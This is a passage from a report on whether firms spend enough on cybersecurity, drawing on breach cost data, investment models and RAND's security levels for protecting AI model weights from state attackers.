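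Most of the people Moore and colleagues interviewed outside government could get money for security. Budgets had grown for 88 per cent of them, and one, whose budget had nearly doubled, had never had a request refused. Forty per cent had met some resistance, but often because senior managers doubted that the security team could carry out so many projects at once. The main constraint was finding skilled staff. It still is in Europe, where 76 per cent of the organisations Philippou and colleagues surveyed had trouble attracting security specialists. Forty-five per cent couldn't find candidates with the right skills, and only 16 per cent blamed uncompetitive salaries.

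Even so, slightly more than half of the executives told Moore and colleagues that their organisations spent too little on security. One reason may be that firms are short of security staff partly for lack of money. One security chief lost a candidate to an employer offering $30,000 more. A higher offer would have filled the post but left the other employer without the candidate. A single firm can fix its shortage by paying more, but firms as a whole can't until higher pay draws more people into the profession, which takes years.

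Security chiefs are also poor judges of how much their firm should spend on security, because they take the blame for a breach but don't bear the loss when security takes money from a new product. They judged other firms more harshly than their own. While 46 per cent thought their own organisation spent about the right amount, only 7 per cent thought their peers did. Of the executives, 64 per cent said that peers spent too little, and 29 per cent that they spent on the wrong things. Firms can see little of each other's defences, so these figures are better evidence of the executives' opinions than of their peers' budgets.

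The sample leans towards firms that take security seriously, because the study's sponsor, IBM, sells security products and found most of the participants. The timing also mattered, because most of the interviews took place while a breach at the health insurer Anthem was in the news. The executive who was never refused called the period "a unique time in the field because of the hype". In the US government, money was the constraint. A federal security chief who noticed a new threat in 2014 had to put the remedy in the procurement plan for 2017.

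Five of the 40 executives felt that senior management didn't support them adequately. Their firms had not recently been harmed by weak security and saw no reason to do more than the law required.

### What firms do after an attack

Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, studied 102 US organisations that had publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. They matched each one with a firm that had not reported an attack, had a similar number of employees and was in the same narrowly defined industry. They used a commercial database to see which security products each firm had in 2018 and 2022, before and after the attacks.

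The database lists 507 security products in twelve categories. Hajizada and colleagues assigned these categories to the five functions in NIST's framework, which are to identify what needs protection, protect it, detect attacks, respond to them and recover. They also singled out four core categories: firewalls, control of who can log in to what, protection for individual devices, and systems that collect and analyse security warnings. The table gives the averages per firm.

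| | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST functions covered (of 5) | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Categories covered (of 12) | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 |
| Core categories covered (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| Security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |

Attacked firms added 0.88 functions and the others added 0.42. The estimated effect of an attack is the difference between them, which is 0.47 when calculated from unrounded figures. Subtracting the other firms' increase removes changes that affected all firms, including the database's new product classification in 2022. Attacked firms also gained 0.64 more core categories than the others, which gained none. They added about 1.5 more products, but the standard error is 0.9, so that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that attacked firms filled gaps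 in their defences is therefore stronger than the evidence that they bought more products overall.

Hajizada and colleagues also report that attacked firms turned towards the largest vendors and those with the broadest range. This result is less certain. They report that in 2022 the average attacked firm had 7.57 security products from the largest vendors but only 6.51 from all vendors, so the two counts must follow different rules.

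The increase suggests that the attacked firms had been spending too little. A firm that had understood its risks and accepted a small chance of a breach would repair the damage and leave its budget alone, because a breach it had already allowed for doesn't change how much it should spend. Firms that broaden their defences after an attack have probably raised their estimate of how likely or how costly the next one is. If the new estimate is right, they had too little protection before, even considering only their own interests. Losses to others don't easily explain the increase, since an attack doesn't in itself make a firm pay for them.

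But there are other explanations. The attack may have raised the firm's risk, for example because criminals now know that its defences are weak, or because customers would be less forgiving a second time. In that case, both the old budget and the new one could be right. The firm may also have been waiting to see where attackers got in before it spent money there. A model by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore shows that this can be sensible. Or the firm may be overspending now, because frightened managers want to be seen to act.

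The data record products, which may be badly installed or never used, rather than spending. They cover only one year before the attacks, so nobody can check whether security was already changing at different rates in the two groups. Some comparison firms may also have suffered attacks they didn't disclose. If those firms improved their security as a result, the true effect of an attack is larger than 0.47.

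Unlike victims of ransomware, victims of espionage often don't know that they have been attacked. If firms mostly reconsider their defences after attacks they notice, espionage will prompt much less spending than ransomware does.

Hajizada and colleagues also looked at every site (a single location of a firm) in the 2022 database. Only 10 per cent had products for four of the five NIST functions, and only 2 per cent for all five. They call this "quite troubling", while noting that the database may miss some products. The 2 per cent figure is low largely because of how they counted. Apart from a mixed "other" category, only IT asset management software counts towards the first function, identifying what needs protection, and just 3.7 per cent of firms had any. A firm that lists its computers in a spreadsheet performs that function but isn't counted as doing so. A branch office may also rely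 on security run from headquarters. Many sites probably have gaps, but 2 per cent is not a good estimate of how many firms are adequately protected.

### Does spending reduce breaches?

In 2018 the firms that criminals would later attack had almost exactly as many security products as the others. The products may still have helped, because attractive targets tend to buy more security, which can hide its benefits, and firms also buy more after an attack. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Angst and others, which found that US hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. For the same reasons, that finding proves little about whether the investment helped.

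Gandal and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using an official Israeli survey from 2020 and 2021. The survey was compulsory and went to 2,500 private businesses with more than ten employees, excluding those in finance, health, education and agriculture. Of the 2,020 that answered, Gandal and colleagues used the 993 that knew of security guidance the government had issued in 2017. These firms had on average 15 of the 20 precautions listed in the survey, and 46 per cent had dealt with an attack in the previous twelve months. Firms with more precautions reported more attacks, which at first sight suggested that precautions made things worse.

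To solve this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects attacks only through the precautions a firm takes. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 guidance. Firms that had done so averaged 15.8 precautions and 42 per cent had dealt with an attack, compared with 14.7 precautions and 49 per cent for the others. If the extra 1.1 precautions explain the whole gap of 7 percentage points, each one lowers the chance of dealing with an attack by about 6 points. After allowing for size, industry and internet use, they estimated a reduction of 4.7 points per precaution.

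Six of the precautions are basic and fairly easy to adopt: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. For large firms with high revenues that sell online and use cloud services, adopting all six lowers the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent. Only 37 per cent of the 993 firms had all six.

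The size of that effect is very uncertain. The estimated reduction is 38 points with a standard error of 22, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a slight increase to a reduction of about 80 points. The instrument could also bias the estimate in either direction. Firms that follow official guidance are probably careful in other ways, such as training their staff, and the estimate includes any benefit from that care. But some firms may have followed the guidance because they had been attacked, which would make precautions look less useful than they are. Gandal and colleagues expect the second bias to be larger and call their estimate conservative.

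The survey also counted any attack that a firm had to handle, including failed attempts. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported harm. If the six precautions prevent harmful and harmless incidents in the same proportion, a fall of 38 points means roughly 4 fewer harmful incidents a year for every hundred firms. A firm should then adopt all six if their combined yearly cost is below about 4 per cent of the loss from a harmful incident. A password rule probably passes that test, while encrypting all of a large firm's files might not. The survey contains no prices, and Gandal and colleagues could not use its answers about harm to measure losses. It is still some of the best evidence that firms neglect safeguards that would save them money, but it does not prove it.

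Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied when American hospitals invest in security, using data on 2,386 hospitals from 2005 to 2009. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson 2013) reports that security bought in advance was associated with fewer failures than security bought in reaction to a breach, and was more cost-effective. If early investment causes the difference, hospitals that wait for a breach are acting against their own interests as well as their patients'. But hospitals that plan ahead may also be better run, which could explain the difference.

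Security products may also do little good in a firm that pays no attention to threats. *Where is IT in Information Security?* (2023), a study of 260 listed US firms over eight years, concludes that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches unless firms also become more aware of security. The study measures awareness by how often security terms appear in a firm's regulatory filings, which is a crude measure because many filings are vague.

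### Banks, hospitals, utilities and small firms

Banks and other financial companies generally do well in comparisons between sectors. *Patterns of cybersecurity performance in corporations* (Doś, Flori and colleagues, 2026) used BitSight's 2022 ratings of companies in the United States, Europe and China, with 1,211 observations. Financial and healthcare companies were more likely to have the top rating than those in the group of other industries. Incentives may help explain the banks' lead, since a bank often bears the loss when someone steals money from it, and financial supervisors check its defences. Banks also seem to treat security more as a matter of risk. In Moore and colleagues' interviews, requests to justify spending by its return were more common in finance than elsewhere, and none of the financial security chiefs reported to the head of IT.

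Larger, more profitable and more indebted companies had worse BitSight ratings. The result for profitable companies counts against the view that firms neglect security because they can't afford it. The result for large companies may be partly due to BitSight's method, because it monitors networks from outside and a large company has more systems in which to find a fault.

Hospitals' security looks much worse than healthcare companies' ratings suggest. CyberMaterial, a cybersecurity news site, reports that ENISA's 2026 assessment places health among seven sectors in a "risk zone", meaning their importance to society exceeds their ability to defend themselves. Drug manufacturers raise the health sector's average, while hospitals struggle with old systems, tight budgets and poor awareness of security. Doś and colleagues took their sample from a database of companies, so their result is probably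 weak evidence about public hospitals.

Water suppliers and railways are also in the risk zone. They entered it because other sectors improved, even though their own security had not deteriorated. An outage in these sectors can cost the public far more than it costs the operator, as in KPMG's railway scenario, so the theory of external loss predicts a gap between importance and protection. But the assessment doesn't show what closing the gap would cost, and an important sector can also be expensive to protect.

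Philippou and colleagues report that small and medium-sized firms spend a high share of their IT budgets on security but have proportionally smaller security teams. Ninety-four per cent of these firms have difficulty attracting security staff, against 83 per cent of large ones. Both figures are above the 76 per cent reported for the whole sample, so the percentages may come from different groups of respondents. *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States and found that larger and high-tech firms tend to act earlier, while small firms vary more.

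Some of those small firms may be right to spend little. In the Israeli survey, only 20 per cent of small firms with low revenues and no significant internet presence had dealt with an attack in the past year, compared with more than 80 per cent of the large and exposed firms, so even a modest security budget may cost these small firms more than it saves. The calculation changes if a small firm has a login to a larger company's network, as Target's heating contractor did, because most of the loss would then fall on its customer.

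## The case that firms limit security spending rationally

Some researchers think that most firms, not just small ones that criminals seldom attack, are right to spend little on security. If a typical breach costs less than the security that would have prevented it, it makes sense for a firm to keep its security budget modest.

### What a typical breach costs

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) describes his analysis of about 12,000 incidents recorded by Advisen, a company that collects loss data for insurers. NetDiligence's interview with him, *Data Breach Costs* (2015), gives the period as 2004 to 2015. The incidents included leaks of personal data, attacks that stole intellectual property or interrupted a business, thefts of account details through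 fake emails or card skimmers, and cases in which a firm itself collected or shared personal information without permission. Romanosky considered the costs of investigating an incident, notifying and supporting customers, paying for credit monitoring, and dealing with lawsuits.

The typical incident cost about $200,000, or 0.4 per cent of the firm's annual revenue. A typical firm spent roughly the same amount on security each year. To justify doubling that budget, it would have to prevent one more typical incident every year, and few firms have incidents that often. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts a typical firm's yearly chance of a significant incident at 9.3 per cent in 2024, up from 2.5 per cent in 2008.

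Romanosky compared the 0.4 per cent with the 5 per cent of revenue that businesses reportedly lose to fraud. He told eWEEK that retailers lose 1.3 per cent to shrinkage, which is mostly stolen stock, and 0.9 per cent to online fraud. He concluded that firms had little reason to spend more on security, and said "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". If so, government pressure to spend more would be unnecessary.

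His comparison understates the gap, because the fraud figure covers a whole year and the 0.4 per cent is the cost of a single incident. A firm with revenue of $100 million would lose $5 million a year to fraud. A typical incident would cost it $400,000, and with a 9.3 per cent chance of an incident each year, its expected loss would be about $37,000 a year. Even perfect security would save the firm less than 1 per cent of what it loses to fraud.

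But the $200,000 is the median cost of an incident, and expected loss depends on the average, which a few enormous losses can pull far above the median. In the Cyentia Institute's figures, which come from a later version of the same database, the average is 23 times the median. At that ratio, the firm's expected loss would be about $860,000 a year instead of $37,000. Fraud would still cost it almost six times as much, so Romanosky's ranking would hold, but a security budget that looked extravagant against the lower figure could be too small. A firm also can't divide its money well just by ranking problems by size, because the next dollar should go where it prevents the most loss, which may be on a small problem with a cheap remedy.

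### Newer figures and the largest losses

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) has the largest recent set of loss figures, based on 69,683 claims on American cyber insurance policies. The table compares its results with the Cyentia Institute's.

| | Cyentia Institute | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Public records, such as company filings and lawsuits | Insurance claims |
| Period | 2015 to 2024 | January 2019 to October 2025 |
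| Median loss | $603,000 | $83,000 |
| Average loss | $14 million | At least $1 million |
| Large losses | 5% above $32 million | 2.5% above $5 million |
| Change in the median | $190,000 (2008) to $2.9 million (2024) | $60,000 (2019) to $110,000 (2024) |

Verizon's median supports the sceptics, and the typical incident probably costs even less. Verizon's loss figures exclude about 31,500 claims on which insurers recorded no payout, often because the loss was smaller than the customer's deductible. The Cyentia Institute's median is higher, probably because expensive breaches are more likely to end up in court or in a company's filings. Both sources show that breaches have become more expensive, even after adjusting for inflation. Still, the Cyentia Institute's median for 2024 is only 0.65 per cent of a firm's annual revenue.

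The sources differ much more on the worst cases. In the Cyentia Institute's data, the top 5 per cent of losses exceed the victim's annual revenue. In Verizon's, the worst 2.5 per cent of losses start at about 7 per cent of revenue for firms with revenue below $25 million, and at no more than 2 per cent for larger ones. The gap is more than tenfold. Public records probably overrepresent disasters, while insurance claims leave out uninsured losses and anything above the policy's limit. Verizon describes its figures as a floor.

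A few events account for much of the money lost to cyber incidents. Large organisations make 2 per cent of cyber claims but account for 51 per cent of the costs, according to Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs*. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS2020 Xtreme* (2020) examines 103 of the largest losses from 2015 to 2019. The median loss was $47 million, and five events cost $1 billion or more. According to the institute's summary, *Information Risk Insights Study, Xtreme Edition*, state-affiliated attackers caused one in five of these events and 43 per cent of the losses. NotPetya accounts for nearly half of the losses caused by state-affiliated attackers. A firm that plans for the typical breach therefore prepares mainly for criminals and accidents.

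Share prices capture some private losses that claims miss, such as customers who leave. The Council of Economic Advisers found an average fall of about 0.8 per cent, but measured only the week after the news. The newest study, ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026), uses prices from 2022 to 2024 and reports a sustained loss of shareholder value across 176 incidents that each affected at least 10,000 people. It covers only serious breaches, and a lasting fall is harder to attribute to a breach than a sudden one because other news also affects the price. Earlier research described in Insurance Journal (2018) also found lasting effects. After an attack, sales growth fell by more than 3 per cent on average, firms took on more debt, and their credit ratings suffered.

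### Unreliable surveys

Surveys usually produce much higher figures than Romanosky's. Insurance Journal (2016) contrasts his $200,000 with the $3.5 million that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, had estimated two years earlier from a survey of 314 companies. Ponemon also conducts a yearly survey for IBM, the latest covering 602 organisations. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach in which attackers used AI at $6 million. Part of the gap arises because these surveys report averages, but surveys also have other problems.

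*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how a few answers can determine a national estimate of cybercrime losses. If one person in a survey of 1,000 reports losing $50,000, scaling the results up to a population of 200 million adds $10 billion to the estimate. If only 2 per cent of people have been victims, the whole estimate comes from about 20 respondents. Low answers don't cancel out exaggerated ones, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

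The US Federal Trade Commission's estimate of the cost of identity theft fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. In 2006 the commission discarded two of about 5,000 survey responses, one of which claimed a loss from stolen intellectual property. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to that year's estimate.

Florêncio and Herley advise readers to ignore any estimate that gives an average without a median. When the average is more than about four times the median, they say, a reliable survey would need an impossibly large sample. Their examples are mostly consumer surveys, but the arithmetic applies to companies too. It casts doubt on the Cyentia Institute's $14 million average, although that figure comes from records rather than people's memories. Verizon withholds its average so that nobody can quote it out of context.

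The criticism shows that the high estimates are unreliable. It doesn't show that the true losses are small.

### Attacks that never happen

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many take poor precautions. Florêncio and Herley explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit across all of them. For example, some people use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose each dog's name costs $1 to find out, and one in 10,000 opens an account worth $2,000. A million names would then cost $1 million and bring in $200,000, so nobody tries it, even though a hundred of those accounts are easy to rob.

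If the same reasoning holds for companies, a long list of unfixed flaws doesn't prove neglect. A firm can sensibly leave a flaw unfixed if no attacker could make money from it.

This argument depends on what an attack costs, and AI may make many attacks cheaper. IBM's survey found that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches. The effect on losses seems limited so far. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports, based on claims handled by the insurance broker Willis, that AI makes existing threats worse but doesn't yet appear as a separate cause of claims. The argument also assumes that the attacker needs to profit from many targets, so it doesn't cover someone who wants to get into one particular account and has to learn only one dog's name.

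### Private reasons to supply security

Even if breaches are expensive for outsiders, it doesn't follow that government should intervene. Coyne and Leeson, in *Who's to Protect Cyberspace?*, accept that in theory firms will supply too little security, because securing their own systems also protects others who don't pay for it. But a firm only needs to capture enough of the benefit to make the effort worthwhile. PayPal encrypts its customers' details because it would otherwise lose customers, and everyone who trades online gains from safer payments. Free email services scan messages for viruses to attract users, whom advertisers then pay to reach. Some firms and individuals contribute without being paid. Microsoft put up $5 million for rewards to help catch virus writers, and many programmers publish security software for anyone to use.

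These examples show that markets supply some security, but not that they supply enough. Coyne and Leeson concede that voluntary contributions can't protect the whole internet. PayPal has a reason to protect the people at risk because they are the customers whose business it wants. A firm has no such reason to protect people who will never buy from it.

Coyne and Leeson's case against government is stronger. An agency can't use profits and losses to judge whether it has bought too much security or too little. To write good rules, it needs to know how much harm a weakness does and how much it would cost to fix, but the firms that could tell it have a strong incentive to understate the harm and overstate the cost. Officials also have their own interests, such as keeping their agency large. But Coyne and Leeson argue that nobody outside the market can calculate the right amount of security, and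 if that is so, nobody can show that the market has reached it.

Like the economists who think firms underspend, they want firms to bear more of the harm they cause. They discuss liability for the operators of insecure systems, tradable permits for vulnerabilities, and insurance that costs less for safer firms. Romanosky also favoured insurance, but in a passage that OODA Loop quotes from his paper, he wrote that there was as yet no evidence that it led firms to improve their security. Willis says that insurance now covers the large majority of cyber losses. That could weaken a firm's reason to spend on security unless premiums closely follow how well each firm protects itself.

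### Why averages mislead

Breach losses are heavy-tailed: very large losses are rare but make up much of the total. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found this pattern across all the incident types and business sectors it examined. The pattern can also appear within a single organisation. *An Empirical Analysis of Cyber Security Incidents at a Large Organization* covers 60,000 events over six years. Most needed only a routine response, but others took orders of magnitude more effort.

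Suppose a firm has a 10 per cent chance of a breach each year. Of every 1,000 breaches at firms like it, 900 cost $100,000, 99 cost $2 million and one costs $1 billion. A safeguard costs $40,000 a year and halves the chance of a breach of any size. Whether the safeguard looks worth buying depends on which figure the firm uses for the cost of a breach.

| Figure used | Cost of a breach | Expected loss per year | Saved by the safeguard |
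|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $100,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Average without the largest loss | $288,000 | $28,800 | $14,400 |
| True average | $1,288,000 | $128,800 | $64,400 |

Only the true average justifies the safeguard, and a firm is unlikely to find it by looking at past breaches. A study of 100 breaches has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the billion-dollar loss, in which case it will usually estimate the average at about $288,000. If it includes that loss, its estimate will be above $10 million. Even accurate data therefore tend to understate the average cost of a breach, and occasionally overstate it greatly. Florêncio and Herley show that exaggerated survey answers inflate estimates, but samples that miss rare disasters produce estimates that are too low.

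The largest losses can also exceed what a firm can pay. If the firm in the example is worth $50 million, its owners can't lose more than that. Suppose the billion dollars consists mainly of claims from customers, who will never recover most of it. The firm's own average loss per breach is then $338,000, and the safeguard saves it only $16,900 a year. The firm is right to refuse the safeguard, although its refusal leaves everyone together $24,400 a year worse off. This case is extreme but possible, since some losses in the Cyentia Institute's 2020 study were nearly 100 times the affected firm's annual revenue.

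### Cheap for the firm, expensive for others

The security expert Bruce Schneier drew the opposite conclusion from Romanosky's results, that the low cost of breaches to firms is a sign of a market failure that governments need to address. In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016), he agrees that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches, but he points out that Romanosky's figures leave out the costs to other people. Romanosky also said that a breach may be bad for the victims without changing how the company behaves.

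Low private losses are consistent with both Schneier's argument and the sceptics'. For a given external loss, a smaller private loss raises the externality ratio γ and puts the firm's best budget further below society's. But a low private loss doesn't show that the external loss is high. When an employee emails a harmless file to the wrong person, for example, the firm loses little because the mistake does little harm to anyone.

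Verizon's insurance claims data give some idea of how much of the harm to outsiders firms end up paying for. Lawsuits, penalties and payment card fines appear in only 6.4 per cent of claims, with a median cost of about $22,000, and fewer than 50 claims involve penalties or fines. The share will probably rise, because lawsuits can take years. Even so, either most breaches do little harm to outsiders or outsiders are rarely compensated. The claims can't show which, because they record what firms pay, not what outsiders lose.

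### What the evidence decides

We can't tell from the loss data whether most firms judge their own interest correctly, because that depends on how much loss another dollar of security would prevent. The Israeli survey described in the previous section offers a rough test. For large, exposed firms, it implied that six basic precautions are worth buying if they cost less than about 4 per cent of the loss from a harmful incident. Verizon's median loss for firms with revenue above $250 million is $283,000, which would justify spending about $11,000 a year. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the average claim at the insurer Chubb from American firms with revenue of at least $1 billion was $4.4 million in 2025, double the 2024 figure. That would justify about $176,000 a year. The precautions might well cost a large firm an amount between those two, so whether it is careless or sensible to skip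 them could depend on how likely it is to suffer a very large loss.

The evidence that society loses is better, at least for some breaches. Customers of the firms that NotPetya hit, for example, lost much more than the firms did, and the firms had no reason to count most of those losses when they set their security budgets. For ordinary breaches, nobody has measured what outsiders lose and never recover, or how much of that loss more security would prevent.

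## What spending buys against a state attacker

Most of the losses in the previous section came from criminals and accidents. A company can't rely on being expensive to attack, or on other companies being easier targets, when the attacker is a state that wants that particular company's secrets and doesn't need a profit.

An attack also costs a state less than the price of the tools suggests. A way into a web browser could take $500,000 to buy or develop, but RAND warns that a state has already paid for such tools and uses them repeatedly, so one more attack adds little to its costs. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, of which eight are probably beyond criminals but within a state's reach.

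Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list attack methods that don't involve breaking into computers, such as bribery, extortion, seduction and getting an agent hired. The experts they consulted considered human sources, including employees who talk too freely, the most serious threat to a developer's know-how. Better software does little to stop an employee with legitimate access from handing over secrets under threat.

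### When giving up is rational

In the Gordon-Loeb model, a state's advantages appear as a high vulnerability v. The same company might have a v of 0.3 against criminals and 0.9 against a state. The model's second breach function, S = v^(αz + 1), gives the chance that an attack succeeds after the company spends z dollars on security. If α is 0.00001 and the potential loss is $400,000, the company should spend about $30,600 against the criminals, which lowers that chance from 30 to 21 per cent. It should spend nothing against the state, because the first dollar would reduce its expected loss by only 38 cents.

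Spending starts to pay once the potential loss exceeds about $1.05 million. The table shows the best budgets against the state for larger losses.

| Potential loss | Best budget | Chance that an attack succeeds | Budget as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $0 | 90% | 0% |
| $10 million | $2.13 million | 9.5% | 24% |
| $100 million | $4.32 million | 0.95% | 4.8% |
| $1 billion | $6.51 million | 0.095% | 0.7% |

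A company that makes no effort to keep states out may therefore be acting rationally, unless its asset is valuable enough to justify the spending. The potential loss already includes the chance of an attack, so if that chance is 10 per cent, a breach has to cost the company more than $10.5 million before any spending on security is worthwhile.

The result depends on the formula, however. With the model's first breach function and β = 1, the company with $400,000 at stake should spend about $90,000 against the same state. The table's bottom row is also hard to believe, because it has $6.5 million of security leaving a state less than one chance in a thousand, although RAND estimates that a state's top-priority operation can cost up to $1 billion. This happens because the formula assumes that every $658,000 halves the risk, however low the risk already is and however much the attacker spends.

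### When partial protection buys little

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that security spending often comes in discrete steps, and defend their smooth curve as a first approximation. That approximation may be poor for state attackers. RAND points out that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, since each gap can be a separate path to the weights.

Suppose a state can reach an asset by four independent routes: a software flaw, a supplier, a bribed employee and physical entry. Each open route works half the time, and the state will try them all. Closing a route costs $1.5 million, and the potential loss is $10 million.

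| Routes closed | Spending | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 94% | $9.4 million |
| 1 | $1.5 million | 88% | $10.3 million |
| 2 | $3 million | 75% | $10.5 million |
| 3 | $4.5 million | 50% | $9.5 million |
| 4 | $6 million | 0% | $6 million |

Closing the first route saves only $625,000, so a manager who approves projects one at a time will reject it and never get to the fourth. But closing all four is well worth the money. A company that closes none of the routes in this example is failing its own owners, even if the breach harms nobody else.

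The best budget here is 64 per cent of the expected loss. The 37 per cent rule would cap spending at about $3.4 million, enough to close only two routes, which gives the worst total in the table. The rule fails here because each route closed removes more risk than the one before. A threshold like this can justify a very large budget, but if each route cost $2.5 million to close, the company should close none of them.

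In practice, no route is ever completely closed, and partial protection still helps against weaker attackers. If criminals can use only two of the four routes, closing those two keeps out the criminals but not the state. A developer can therefore benefit from RAND's lower security levels even if it never reaches the top ones.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way. The draft level 5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing secure buildings and getting chip makers to add protective features. They aim to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a developer to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. This early spending may stop no attacks for years, but without it the developer might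 not be able to reach level 5 in time.

### An attacker who responds

*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) models an attacker who, unlike those in the examples so far, responds to what the company spends. The company spends first, and the attacker sees the result before deciding how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability s, so at least one of y independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^y. A successful attacker gains G.

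The attacker adds attempts as long as another one is worth its cost. It doesn't attack at all if s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to c/G when attempts are cheap compared with the prize. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that lowers s to this threshold the "price of deterrence".

In one of their examples, with amounts read here as millions of dollars, a successful attack would lose the company $10 million and gain the attacker the same amount. Each attempt costs the attacker $1 million and has a 75 per cent chance of success if the company spends nothing on security. Spending z million dollars divides that chance by z + 1, as in the first Gordon-Loeb breach function. The model allows fractions of an attempt.

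| Spending | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | $9.3 million |
| $1.74 million | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | $8.6 million |
| $5 million | 12.5% | 2.2 | 25% | $7.5 million |
| $6.88 million | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | $6.9 million |

Under the original Gordon-Loeb model, the best budget is the $1.74 million in the second row. Against this attacker, that budget nearly doubles the number of attempts, because the prize is still worth several tries. The company does best to spend enough to deter the attacker entirely, which takes about four times as much, or 92 per cent of the expected loss as calculated in the original model.

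In Ebel and Mitra's model, the best budget is always one of three kinds: enough to deter every attack, a smaller amount that accepts some attacks, or nothing. A small change in the starting vulnerability can move a company from one kind to another. The attacker's gain matters just as much. If the attacker in the example stood to gain $1 billion, deterrence would cost about $749 million, and a company with $10 million at stake should spend nothing.

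A state that badly wants an AI model may look like this second attacker. The mathematical model may even understate the difficulty of defence, since it treats attempts as independent, while a real attacker can learn from each failure. But states have to ration their best operations. If only a level 5 operation can breach a developer, a state has to make that developer one of its few top priorities. Defences that would fail against such an operation can therefore still prevent a theft by making the attack less likely. The original Gordon-Loeb model does not account for this benefit.

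### What levels 4 and 5 would take

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government, and listed measures for each level. The table gives some of them.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Stored weights | Central storage with restricted management | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A network with no outside connection, except for weights in production use |
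| Staff | A programme against insider threats | Occasional integrity tests | Supervision of everyone who enters |
| Suppliers | Security to match the developer's own | Audited hardware and a strict list of approved software | In-house products, or an extremely reliable source |

The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. If only one gigabyte a day could leave the building, copying out a two-terabyte file would take about five and a half years, even for an attacker who had defeated every other defence. Thiergart and colleagues include such a limit in their draft standard and allow larger transfers only on encrypted disks that staff carry between sites. They concede that this might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

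The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, a developer that pays for level 5 is wasting its money, because the extra measures are either unnecessary or useless. Paying for level 5 makes sense only if its measures work and those of the lower levels are not enough.

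The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, and others saw no need for that. Some thought that limiting outgoing data was extremely useful and caused legitimate users little trouble, while others called it ineffective and harmful. The most controversial measures were those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. But the experts overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read. Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips still fall short of what level 5 needs.

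*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each added layer costs much more than the one before, and that level 5 is beyond what private firms can provide. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models. It presents a level 5 design for them and concludes that operators can build it today with proven technology. In 2024 RAND had considered level 5 not yet possible. The new design requires fixed software, limited outside connections and tight restrictions on entry, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that trains new models and sells online access to millions of customers couldn't do most of its work in such a data centre.

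### The 2023 intrusion at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people who used Microsoft's online service, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included private experts, investigated the intrusion. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", which implies that better security at Microsoft could have stopped a state attacker.

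The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company had stopped replacing such keys by hand after a large outage, and had not finished a system to replace them automatically. A separate flaw allowed a key for consumer accounts to open the accounts of governments and companies. Other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. The US State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its own staff had set up. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence, and the British victims didn't have that log.

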